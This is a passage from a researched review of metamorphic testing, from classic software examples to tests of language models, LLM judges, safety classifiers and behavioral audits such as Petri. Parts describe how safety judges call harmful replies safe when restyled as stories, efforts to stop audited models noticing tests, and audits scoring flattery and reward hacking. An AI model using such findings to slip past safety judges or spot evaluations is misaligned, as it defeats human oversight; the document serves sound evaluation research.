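One of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The program looks at the middle entry and then continues in the left or right half, but a bug makes it skip the first entry of the right half. Given 25, it correctly returns position 6. The tester then searches for the neighbors of 25, which are 18 and 40 and should be at positions 5 and 7. The program reports that neither is in the list, which reveals the bug.

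For the route planner, they suggested swapping the start and the destination. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance must stay the same. If the planner returns two different distances, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct distance.

Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* that researchers used equations between outputs to check numerical programs before metamorphic testing existed. Metamorphic testing extended the idea to inequalities and any other kind of relation.

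### Two worked examples

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule about two or more runs of the same program. If *f* is the program and x₁, …, xₙ are its inputs, with *n* at least 2, the rule has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. A tester takes an existing input, the *source case*, and transforms it into a second input, the *follow-up case*, so that Rᵢ holds between them. If the outputs break Rₒ, at least one of them is wrong, though the test does not show which.

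A program that computes sines should return the same value for 1 and for π − 1, apart from rounding, because sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every number *x*. The table shows how a correct program and three faulty ones would do on this check.

| Program | Output for 1 | Output for π − 1 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.841 | 0.841 | Holds |
| Uses the approximation x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 | 0.842 | 0.880 | Violated |
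| Returns the sine with the wrong sign | −0.841 | −0.841 | Holds |
| Always returns 0 | 0 | 0 | Holds |

The approximation is accurate near zero but less accurate further away, so it violates the relation. The last two programs pass because each produces two outputs that are wrong in the same way.

A second relation catches one of them. If a + b = x, then

sin(x) = sin(a) · sin(π/2 − b) + sin(π/2 − a) · sin(b).

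Reversing the sign of every sine changes the sign of the left side but not the right, because each product on the right contains two reversed values. The program that always returns 0 also satisfies this relation, and the simplest way to catch it is to check a known value, such as sin(π/2) = 1. Known values and metamorphic relations therefore work best together, like the null cases and positive controls in earlier sections.

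The second example is a search engine. Adding a word to a query should narrow the search, so the number of results should not rise:

Count(q) ≥ Count(q + k).

Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, which reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", so the relation held. A bug that made the engine return pages containing either word instead of both would give the longer query more results and violate the relation. But if the engine lost a random half of its pages, both counts would fall by about half and the relation would still hold. Google's counts are also approximate, so a small violation could come from the estimate rather than the search.

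### From scientific software to language

Segura and colleagues found 119 papers on metamorphic testing published between 1998 and 2015, covering more than a dozen areas of application. Scientific software is an obvious one, since researchers write simulations to learn results they don't already know. Compilers, which translate source code into a form a computer can run, are another. If two programs must behave identically, their compiled versions should too, so the tester can compare what they do without checking the translation itself. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) lists real faults that testers had found with the method in two C compilers, a bioinformatics program and a wireless metering system.

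Machine-learning programs also lack an oracle, because nobody knows in advance what a correctly written program should learn from new data. But a tester may know, for example, that shuffling the training examples should not change a particular method's result.

Programs that involve chance can give different outputs for the same input, so they need a different comparison. Guderlei and Mayer proposed running the source and follow-up cases many times and comparing the two sets of outputs with a statistical test. The fake-date tests of AI forecasters described earlier follow this design.

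In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues brought these ideas to language software in a method called CheckList. It sorts tests into three types:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a simple case with a known answer, such as a plainly negative sentence that a sentiment classifier should label negative.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing the name of one city with another.
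- A *directional test* makes a change that should move the output a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. Adding an insult to a review, for instance, should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests use metamorphic relations. Minimum functionality tests need a known answer, but they catch failures that the other two can miss. A classifier that labels every sentence neutral would pass all the invariance tests and the directional test about insults.

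Large organizations also use metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) names Meta, NASA and Google, and cites reports on a web-based simulation at Meta and randomized compiler testing at Google.

### Half a million tests of language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni's *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) is the broadest study of this kind on language models. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. For most of these relations, the output should stay the same, and for the next largest group it should change.

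The researchers built 36 of the relations into a tool called LLMORPH and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, models from 2023 and 2024. The models answered questions about a passage, decided whether one sentence follows from another, rated sentiment, and named the relation between two people or things.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a separate description of the tool, gives an example. GPT-4o was given a text saying that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form, using only this information. It answered "unknown". When the tool added random spaces to the text, the model answered "cirque". The researchers consider "unknown" correct because, they say, cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. But glaciers carve cirques, so a human annotator could easily have hesitated over the label. The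 test doesn't need that label, because extra spaces don't change which answer is correct.

On average, the outputs violated the expected relation in 18% of tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2. The rate varied more between tasks, from 12% for answering questions to 32% for naming relations.

All the source cases came from datasets with known answers, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model's first answer was right. The shares below are rounded averages:

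| | First answer correct | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The first answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and the relation held in nearly three-quarters of those. A model that misinterprets a question often misinterprets its paraphrase in the same way. Some of the answers counted as wrong were acceptable alternatives to the dataset's label, especially when the task was to name a relation, so the true number of missed errors is somewhat lower.

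The main benefit of the method is finding the 11% of tests in the lower left. In these tests, the model answered the original question correctly, which an ordinary benchmark would have counted as a success, but its answers to the two versions were inconsistent. Not all of these inconsistencies were real errors.

### When the test is at fault

A program for squaring numbers has a fault if it breaks the rule (−x)² = x², because the rule is exact. Relations for language are rarely exact. A model should give the same answer to a question and its paraphrase only if the two mean the same thing, and the program that compares the answers has to recognize when they agree. If either condition fails, the test reports an error the model did not make.

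Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real errors. They took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a rare kind of violation counted as much as a common one. The share of real errors among all reported violations could therefore be higher or lower than 62%. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% across relations and tasks.

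Most false alarms came from the rewriting step. One relation assumes that a misspelled word should not change the answer, but the tool turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, which could confuse a human reader too. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review can justifiably raise the sentiment score, though the same change is harmless in many questions. The researchers used Hermes 2 for the more complex rewrites and had not formally validated its output.

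Other false alarms came from how the tool compared answers. It used a small language model to score the similarity of two texts and treated a score above 0.8 as agreement. It often failed to match "unknown" with a longer sentence that meant the same thing. When the question was how Charles II was related to Charles I, it also counted "son" and "successor" as a contradiction, although both are true.

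Earlier studies of language software reported false-alarm rates between 0% and 57%, so the problem is not specific to large language models. False alarms limit what a developer can learn from a raw violation rate. A model with an 18% violation rate may be wrong on far fewer than 18% of the rewritten questions, and may also make many errors that the relations don't reveal.

Repeating a test is of limited help. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violations nine more times. Of these, 28% recurred every time, while 39% appeared in no more than half of the ten runs. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, which is reasonable for the overall rate, but a single violation is weak evidence about one input. Repetition also did not separate real errors from false alarms, since rerunning a test does not fix a bad paraphrase. Among the violations checked by hand, 21% of the real ones and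 23% of the false ones appeared in all ten runs.

Developers can reduce false alarms in several ways:

- They can choose tasks with a fixed set of answers. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another has only three possible answers, and comparing them caused no false alarms.
- They can review the violations with the largest differences first, or those from relations with a good record.
- They can use test data to narrow a relation, as *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) proposes. If a relation fails only for certain inputs, it may not apply to them. But the program could also have a real fault there, so someone has to check before excluding them.
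- They can track changes over time. Terragni suggests rerunning the same tests whenever the model or prompt changes. If the tests produce a steady number of false alarms, a sudden rise in violations is still informative.

### Relations based on formal logic

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the main source of false alarms by rewriting formulas instead of sentences. Their source cases come from three sets of reasoning problems. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion in both English and formal logic, and the model must say whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises.

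The program changes the formal version using a rule that provably preserves its meaning, and a language model translates the result back into English. For example, the premise that all social media applications have chat or video features becomes the premise that every application either is not a social media application or has one of those features. Other rules reorder the premises, replace "social media application" with "property P" throughout, or add an obviously false alternative to the conclusion, such as "or five times five equals one".

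Zhou and colleagues used 20 types of relation, generated 76,298 pairs of problems, and tested 3,091 of the pairs on six models, all from 2025 or earlier. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the lowest violation rate at 20.8%, GPT-5.2 had 26.8%, and DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest at 29.4%. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, but the two reasoning models did not allow this setting, so their rates may include answers that would have changed even if the same problem had been asked twice.

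Changing the conclusion caused violations in 33.8% of pairs and renaming things or properties in 33.1%, compared with 16.3% for changes to the list of premises. In one case, a model correctly answered "true" to a problem about text-summarization software, but answered "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful terms. The logic was the same, so the model had probably relied on the meanings of the words.

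To estimate false alarms, Zhou and colleagues sampled 360 violations at random. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 as possible mistakes in the test, and human checkers confirmed five of these, or 1.4% of the sample. This is far below the 38% implied by Cho and colleagues' hand check, and starting from formal logic probably explains much of the difference. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. Nobody checked the other 306 by hand, so the count leaves out any mistakes GPT-5.4 missed. GPT-5.4 also compared each new problem only with its formula. If the original formula did not match the original English, the two English versions could differ in meaning even after a perfect translation.

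Exact relations do not help when a model makes the same mistake twice. GPT-5.2 got the source problem wrong in 26.7% of pairs. In 16.4% of all pairs, it gave the same wrong answer both times, so the relations caught fewer than two in five of its errors on source problems.

A falling violation rate is therefore not always good news. These are the results for DeepSeek Reasoner under three prompts:

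| Prompt | Both answers right | Answers differ | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 49.9% | 20.7% | 29.4% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |
| Step-by-step instruction with worked examples | 69.8% | 20.5% | 9.8% |

The first and third prompts had almost the same violation rate, but the model was right on both versions far more often with the third. Switching from the first prompt to the second raised the violation rate by nearly nine points but also made the model more accurate, because many consistent errors became inconsistent ones. A developer who only minimized violations would have chosen the plain question over the step-by-step prompt.

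### Choosing relations

Testers usually write relations by hand, which requires knowing what the program should do. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) describes this as slow and expensive work for experienced specialists. Liu and colleagues, however, gave students with no commercial experience a short training in the method and asked them to find relations for five Java programs. A small number of diverse relations found about as many planted faults as an oracle did. But the programs were modest and had clear specifications, and relations for open-ended language tasks are much less precise.

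Software can also help find relations. Segura and colleagues describe one method that runs a program repeatedly and searches for equations connecting its inputs and outputs, such as cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1. An expert still has to confirm each equation, because one derived from a faulty program may describe the fault.

Some relations find far more faults than others. One important property is *tightness*, or how hard the relation is to satisfy by chance. The relation sin(x) = sin(π − x) is tight, while a rule that two sines must differ is loose because almost any pair of wrong values would satisfy it.

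Tightness may explain an odd result in Cho and colleagues' data. Two of their relations chain inferences between sentences and require only that the model not call the last pair a contradiction. Two of the three possible answers meet this requirement, and almost no test violated either relation. (A later section on evaluators that contradict themselves covers stricter rules of this kind, including transitivity.) In contrast, another relation requires the model's answer to reverse when the test swaps two people or things in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child. This relation failed in 80% of tests, and they list it among those with few false alarms.

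They also recommend a relation in which putting nouns and adjectives in capital letters should strengthen the sentiment score. This relation failed in 21% of tests, but it depends on the convention that capitals add emphasis. A developer whose classifier is meant to ignore capitals would have no reason to treat those failures as faults.

For conventional software, relations tend to find more faults when the source and follow-up cases make the program run differently. Segura and colleagues review a study of 83 faulty programs that found a strong correlation between this difference and the number of faults found. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) measures the difference by counting the code that runs for some of the inputs but not all. This lets testers compare relations before they have found any bugs. The measure would be of little use for a language model, which runs practically the same code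 for every prompt.

Testers can also apply several relations in a row and compare only the first and last outputs, which saves runs. Segura and colleagues report that such combinations usually find at least as many faults as the separate relations, provided the relations are about equally tight. Combining relations is riskier with language, because each rewrite may change the meaning. If each rewrite preserves the meaning 95% of the time, three in a row preserve it only about 86% of the time.

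Testing takes more work as the number of relations grows. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) reports that testers typically use five to nine relations, and Terragni recommends starting with five to ten that are specific to the system under test.

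## Metamorphic tests of LLM judges

How the score should change in a metamorphic test of an LLM judge depends on what the judge is scoring. Adding bullet points should not change a score for faithfulness, which measures whether a summary sticks to its source, but it could reasonably change a score for professionalism. Adding a relevant detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage. A tester who applied the same rule about length to the concision and coverage judges would report a fault in one that works properly.

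### From a requirement to a test case

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, had an AI agent choose these relations. The agent reads a judge's instructions, its code and some sample inputs, and works from six requirements meant for any scorer. In their usual senses, these are:

- *Monotonicity*: more of the property should not lower the score.
- *Subadditivity*: the score for a combined text should not exceed the sum of the scores for its parts.
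- *Repeatability*: the same input should get the same score.
- *Robustness*: irrelevant changes should not move the score.
- *Dynamic range*: the judge should use enough of its scale to separate good from bad.
- *Calibration*: a score should mean what it is supposed to mean, such as a probability.

One of their examples is a test for a judge of toxic language:

1. The agent identifies a *capability* that the judge needs, in this case recognizing toxic language that contains no profanity.
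2. It combines the capability with monotonicity to write a *recipe*, which states a change and its expected effect. The change is to add belittling language without profanity, and the toxicity score should not fall.
3. It applies the recipe to a sample text to make a *test case*. The source case is a neutral sentence about a neighborhood program that includes energy audits. The follow-up case adds that the local association functions at about the level of a daycare room, and that anything sent to it should be in very large print, with pictures.
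4. The judge scores both texts, and a program checks the expected relation

s_follow-up ≥ s_source − ε,

where ε is a tolerance for random variation in the scores. If the source case scores 0.05 and ε is 0.02, a follow-up score of 0.04 passes and 0.01 fails.

This relation is loose because a judge that misses the insult and gives both texts 0.05 still passes. Requiring the score to rise by more than ε would catch this error, but would also fail a judge that already gave the source case the highest possible score.

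### How many generated cases are valid

A failed test counts against the judge only if the test is sound. Ludwick and Hsiao set three conditions for a valid case. The recipe must fit the judge's criterion (*A*), the new text must actually carry out the change (*Z*), and the expected relation must apply to that particular pair of texts (*I*). The share of valid cases is

P(valid) = P(A) × P(Z given A) × P(I given A and Z).

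If each rate were 0.9, only about 73% of cases would be valid (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). Each rate covers only the cases that met the earlier conditions, so the formula doesn't assume that the three conditions are independent.

The measured rates were 0.812, 0.708 and 0.987, so about 57% of cases were valid. The second step was the weakest. In about 29% of cases with a suitable recipe, the agent's text did not make the change the recipe called for.

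Ludwick and Hsiao discard invalid cases. They group the cases from each recipe into a *test family*, and count a family as validated if at least six of its ten sampled cases are valid.

### Comparison with a fixed library

Ludwick and Hsiao compared their tool with the *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), an open-source tool from the research organization RAND. The harness gives any judge a fixed set of tests, including layout changes, paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, exact repeats, and rewrites that should reverse the verdict. They ran both tools on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the test cases for both.

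SANE produced 108 different recipes that fitted a judge's criterion, and the harness had seven. That comparison flatters SANE, because the harness reuses its recipes. Counting each use of a recipe on a judge separately gives these figures:

| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes tried on a judge | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that fitted the criterion | 108 | 25 |
| Validated test families | 77 | 21 |
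| Families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |

SANE has 3.7 times as many validated families as the harness, but a similar share of its recipes passed validation (58% against 60%). Its advantage is the number and variety of its tests. It found faults in all five judges, while the harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity. The gap narrows if all ten sampled cases must be valid. SANE then keeps 22 families, 8 of which found a fault, and the harness keeps 14, 7 of which found a fault.

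Some of these faults could be due to chance, because each judge scored each input only once and a single violation is enough to count a whole family as finding a fault. The tolerance ε absorbs small variations in scores but not an occasional large one.

The best evidence for SANE comes from a comparison with human labels. Ludwick and Hsiao used 11 models as faithfulness judges and ranked them by the share of tests they passed. They also ranked the models by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful texts in FaithBench, a human-labeled benchmark. The rank correlation with the FaithBench ranking, which would be 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the harness.

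A correlation of 0.852 is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 11 judges (p = 0.0015). The harness's low correlation is less certain, with a rough 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.7. The harness also had only 55 valid faithfulness cases against SANE's 165, and most judges passed nearly all of them, which left little difference between judges to rank. The result supports SANE's faithfulness tests, but there is no similar check for the other four criteria.

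### Telling a fault from noise

Dev and colleagues tested their harness on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that changes of layout disrupt judges more than changes of wording. Their results for exact repeats weaken this conclusion. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected grade to 60% of paraphrased essays and to between 35% and 52.5% of reformatted ones, depending on the type of formatting. But they gave the expected grade to only 37.5% of unchanged essays, so layout cannot explain most of the failures on reformatted ones.

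The samples were also very small, with about ten items per test on most benchmarks. On a benchmark of questions about national security and public safety, the order was reversed, and judges did worse on paraphrases (57.5%) than on any kind of reformatting (72.5% or more).

A tester can avoid this problem by running the judge several times on unchanged inputs and measuring how often its verdict changes. This rate is the *noise floor*, and a change to the input counts as having an effect only if it changes verdicts more often than that. *MAWILE* (2026), a newer tool for auditing judges, begins with these repeated runs. It then varies the judge's prompt and scoring guide as well as the answers.

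### Language models that check the tests

In SANE, a language model writes the tests and another language model decides whether they are valid. GPT-5.2 voted three times on each recipe and each case, and no person reviewed the results. Ludwick and Hsiao compared the five judges with human labels, but that comparison doesn't show whether the test cases are valid.

Shared blind spots could distort the results in two ways. If GPT-5.2 accepts a faulty case, a judge that handles it correctly will be counted as failing. Wrongly rejecting a valid case is harder to notice. For example, if GPT-5.2 doesn't recognize a subtle insult as toxic, it will reject the case because the text doesn't seem to make the intended change, and the test suite will lose the cases that language models find hardest.

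Using models from several companies helps less than it might seem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often leading judges make the same mistakes on a set of human preferences, and found an average correlation of 0.44 between the errors of six of them. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9.

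Three votes from one model are probably worth even less relative to their number. Adding five open-weight judges, which made different mistakes, raised the figure to 3.8.

Human review can make a large difference, depending on the task. Dev and colleagues read their generated cases and changed none for three of their four benchmarks. For the fourth, a model had edited transcripts of AI agents to insert a violation, and people had to correct 14 of the 16, mainly because that model's safety training interfered with the edits. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) plants errors in medical answers and uses GPT-5.6 Luna to check whether each error is of the right type and could affect the patient's care. Programs and clinicians provide further checks.

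### Planted errors

Adding a mistake to an answer should lower its score, so planted errors serve as a positive control for a judge. The best-known collection is FBI, which Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. It covers 22 categories of error in writing, facts, instruction following and reasoning, such as a misspelled word, a wrong date or a formula for the wrong quantity. GPT-4-Turbo inserted the errors, and graduate students checked every one against the original answer. Of the 2,400 cases, 1,884 contain an error and the other 516 are null cases, which contain a harmless change.

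These are some of the results, with the share of errors that each judge missed:

| Judge and prompt | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless changes not penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, explanation and score | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a scoring guide | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with the original answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |
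| Llama-3-70B, with the original answer | 3% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 13% |

In the first two rows, a miss means the score did not change. In the last two, the judge could see the original answer, and a miss means it gave the faulty answer a perfect score.

The scoring guide made GPT-4-Turbo ignore more harmless changes but also more errors, much as a stricter prompt did with Qwen2.5-32B on the checklist answers. Part of the reason may be that the scale ran only from 1 to 3, which left little room to penalize one misspelling. A scale from 1 to 5 helped slightly. Llama-3-70B gave almost nothing a perfect score, as the last column shows, so the other columns make it look like a better judge than it is. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes mentioned an error in its explanation without lowering the score.

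All these models are old, so their miss rates are weak evidence about current judges, but the design is still in use. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) plants errors in the records of AI agents that order tests and medication. Six open-weight judges score the correct and faulty versions separately, and a flag counts only if the planted error caused it, so a judge that flags everything would get no credit. *BabelJudge* (2026) creates labels in several languages by damaging good answers, and found that one small judge's reliability score differed by 23 points between Hindi and Swahili.

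### The same answer with a different author

Some of the cleanest metamorphic tests change only what the judge reads about the answer's author. Because the answer isn't rewritten, its meaning can't change by accident. If the criterion concerns the answer itself, the score should stay the same.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To avoid recognizable writing styles, they had each model choose 20 sentences from the same list of 200 as ingredients for a story. The models then graded these selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The prompt labeled each selection as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and the label was true half the time.

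Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when labeled as the judge's own. The true author made no measurable difference. All ten judges favored the "own" label. Compared with their scores for unlabeled selections, six judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the "other model" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores for both labels, but by less for "own".

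Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. Studies that only compare a judge's scores for its own and other models' work may therefore report favoritism when the judge's own work is better.

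Choosing story ingredients is an unusual task, so the researchers repeated the test with 90 full research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a 10-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. These shifts are small, and most judges never see an author's name. They matter most in systems that ask a model to grade and revise its own draft. Leaving the author out of the prompt could largely prevent them.

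### Safety judges and style

A *safety judge* classifies a model's reply to a harmful request as safe or unsafe. Developers use these judges to measure how often a model gives dangerous help, so a judge whose verdicts depend on tone can make a model look safer than it is.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as a story. A human annotator labeled the new versions without seeing the old labels and agreed with them at least 99% of the time. These are the shares of harmful replies that four open safety judges called safe:

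| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The 24-point rise for HarmBench's judge amounts to 12 more misses among 50 harmful replies. The story style also made the first three judges flag fewer harmless replies, so it seems to have made them more lenient overall. Part of the effect could come from the rewriting, since a story may be vaguer than the original but still harmful enough for a person to give it the same yes-or-no label.

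Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by adding a fixed piece of text before or after each reply and leaving the reply byte-for-byte unchanged. They tested eight judges on 600 replies and measured each judge's noise floor. Text that changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer, reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. For every other LLM judge, the figure was 0.6% or less. Text that made a new claim had a larger effect on the two weak judges, but it arguably changes the message's content as well as its tone.

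People reviewed 100 of the reversed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark's original label was wrong. About half of the 100 came from a simple keyword program included for comparison, so the 90% is weaker evidence about LLM judges than it appears. One LLM judge, DeepSeek-Chat, changed its verdict on 4.8% of replies when it judged them again unaltered, a higher rate than with any added text. Without measuring this noise floor, the researchers could have mistaken its inconsistency for sensitivity to style.

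Tone alone therefore had a small effect on most of these judges, which were mainly cheaper models rather than the strongest available. GPT-4o-mini was much more stable with a shorter prompt that told it to grade only the harmful content.

### The same policy in different words

Many safety judges receive a written policy along with the material they judge. The policy defines the right verdict, so testers can check two relations. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdict, and relaxing the policy should change some verdicts from unsafe to safe.

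Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tried both on judges of AI agents' actions. A language model reworded the policy, and a rewrite counted as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it preserved six features, such as the exceptions and the burden of proof. They accepted 97% of the rewrites at the first attempt. In the table, the noise floor has already been subtracted from the two columns for equivalent rewrites:

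| Judge | Noise floor | All equivalent rewrites | Exceptions moved to the front | Strict policy relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. Relaxing the policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and 515 of those 516 changes were in the expected direction. Equivalent rewrites changed far fewer. Still, moving the exceptions changed 9% of verdicts, which is enough to affect a close comparison between two agents.

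They also rate GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, as "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts involved clear cases and equivalent policies. But its real weakness is that it changed its verdict 6.3% of the time when it read the same policy twice. It changed its verdict no more often after a rewrite, so random variation could explain all of those changes.

Paraphrasing a policy is riskier than paraphrasing an ordinary question, because one word can change what the policy forbids. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason to use trivial mechanical edits instead.

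A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by responding too little to its instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) and found that the judges rarely changed their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their default standard. A test that relaxes the policy can detect this failure, but one that only rewords it can't, because the correct verdict stays the same.

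### Judges in behavioral audits

In an automated behavioral audit, one model (the *auditor*) holds long conversations with the model under test (the *target*), and a judge scores the transcripts. Petri is a widely used open-source tool for this. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures meant to make it harder for the target to notice that it is being tested.

Nobody knows the correct safety score for a target, but a researcher can create two targets and know which one should score higher. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary models with copies altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The metamorphic relation is that the altered copy should get the lower safety score. They used eight Norwegian-language scenarios about safety and law, and ran each combination of models ten times.

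The AUC for separating ordinary from altered models was between 0.89 and 1.00 with the larger auditors and judges. Petri passed the same kind of test. This is an easy positive control, because a model that no longer refuses differs greatly from the original. Two models that a company is choosing between may be much more similar.

An audit's score also depends on the auditor and the judge. The researchers estimated that the target explained 52% of the variation in scores, the auditor 28% and the judge 25%, each after allowing for the other two (these shares can overlap, so they need not add up to 100%). A harsh judge tends to lower every target's score, so much of its influence should cancel out in a comparison between two targets. But a different auditor asks different questions and can change which target looks safer.

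A judge can rank targets correctly and still miss serious failures. Of the failures that GPT-5 considered severe, the smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% as minor or acceptable. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 disagreed with itself in this way 4% of the time. GPT-5's verdicts are only a reference, so some of the disagreements could be GPT-5's mistakes.

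An audit judge's reliability also depends on which question it answers. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3 score the same Petri transcripts and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 for the behaviors under investigation, such as flattery and reward hacking, but only from −0.04 to 0.15 for the realism of the scenario. An auditor who uses one judge's realism score to argue that the target could not have recognized the test is relying on a number that another judge would probably not reproduce. Transcripts of real conversations would make good positive controls for that score, since a sound judge should rate them as realistic.

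## Contradictions among an evaluator's own verdicts

If a judge picks a different winner when the order of two answers is swapped, one of its verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody can say which. The same reasoning applies to larger sets of verdicts and to evaluators that return probabilities.

### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 0.60 probability of happening and a 0.55 probability of not happening. If it treats these numbers as fair prices for bets that pay $1, someone can sell it both bets for $1.15. Exactly one of them pays out, so the seller gains $0.15 whatever happens. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a *Dutch book*. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that some probability distribution fits all of them, exactly when no Dutch book exists.

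Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this theorem to measure incoherence, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) had proposed. They calculate the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. In the example, selling half of each bet stakes one unit in total and guarantees a profit of 0.075. This profit equals the size of the smallest correction that makes the forecasts coherent, which here lowers each by 0.075, to 0.525 and 0.475. True probabilities are always coherent, so at least one of the two forecasts must be off by at least 0.075.

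### Systems stronger than their examiners

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using contradictions to test systems that are better at a task than anyone who could grade them. The tests check for violations of metamorphic relations that are simple enough for a person to understand.

The main example was chess programs, chosen because they already play far better than people. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change the expected result. Swapping the two sides' positions should not change the rating either, nor should rotating or reflecting a board that has no pawns and no castling. On 400,000 positions from real games, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.25 after 0.05% of forced moves and 0.01% of side swaps. On 200,000 artificial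 positions without pawns, it changed by that much after 0.6% of rotations and reflections.

These failures are rare but can be severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A deliberate search for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, so we can learn little about the worst positions from a low failure rate on ordinary ones.

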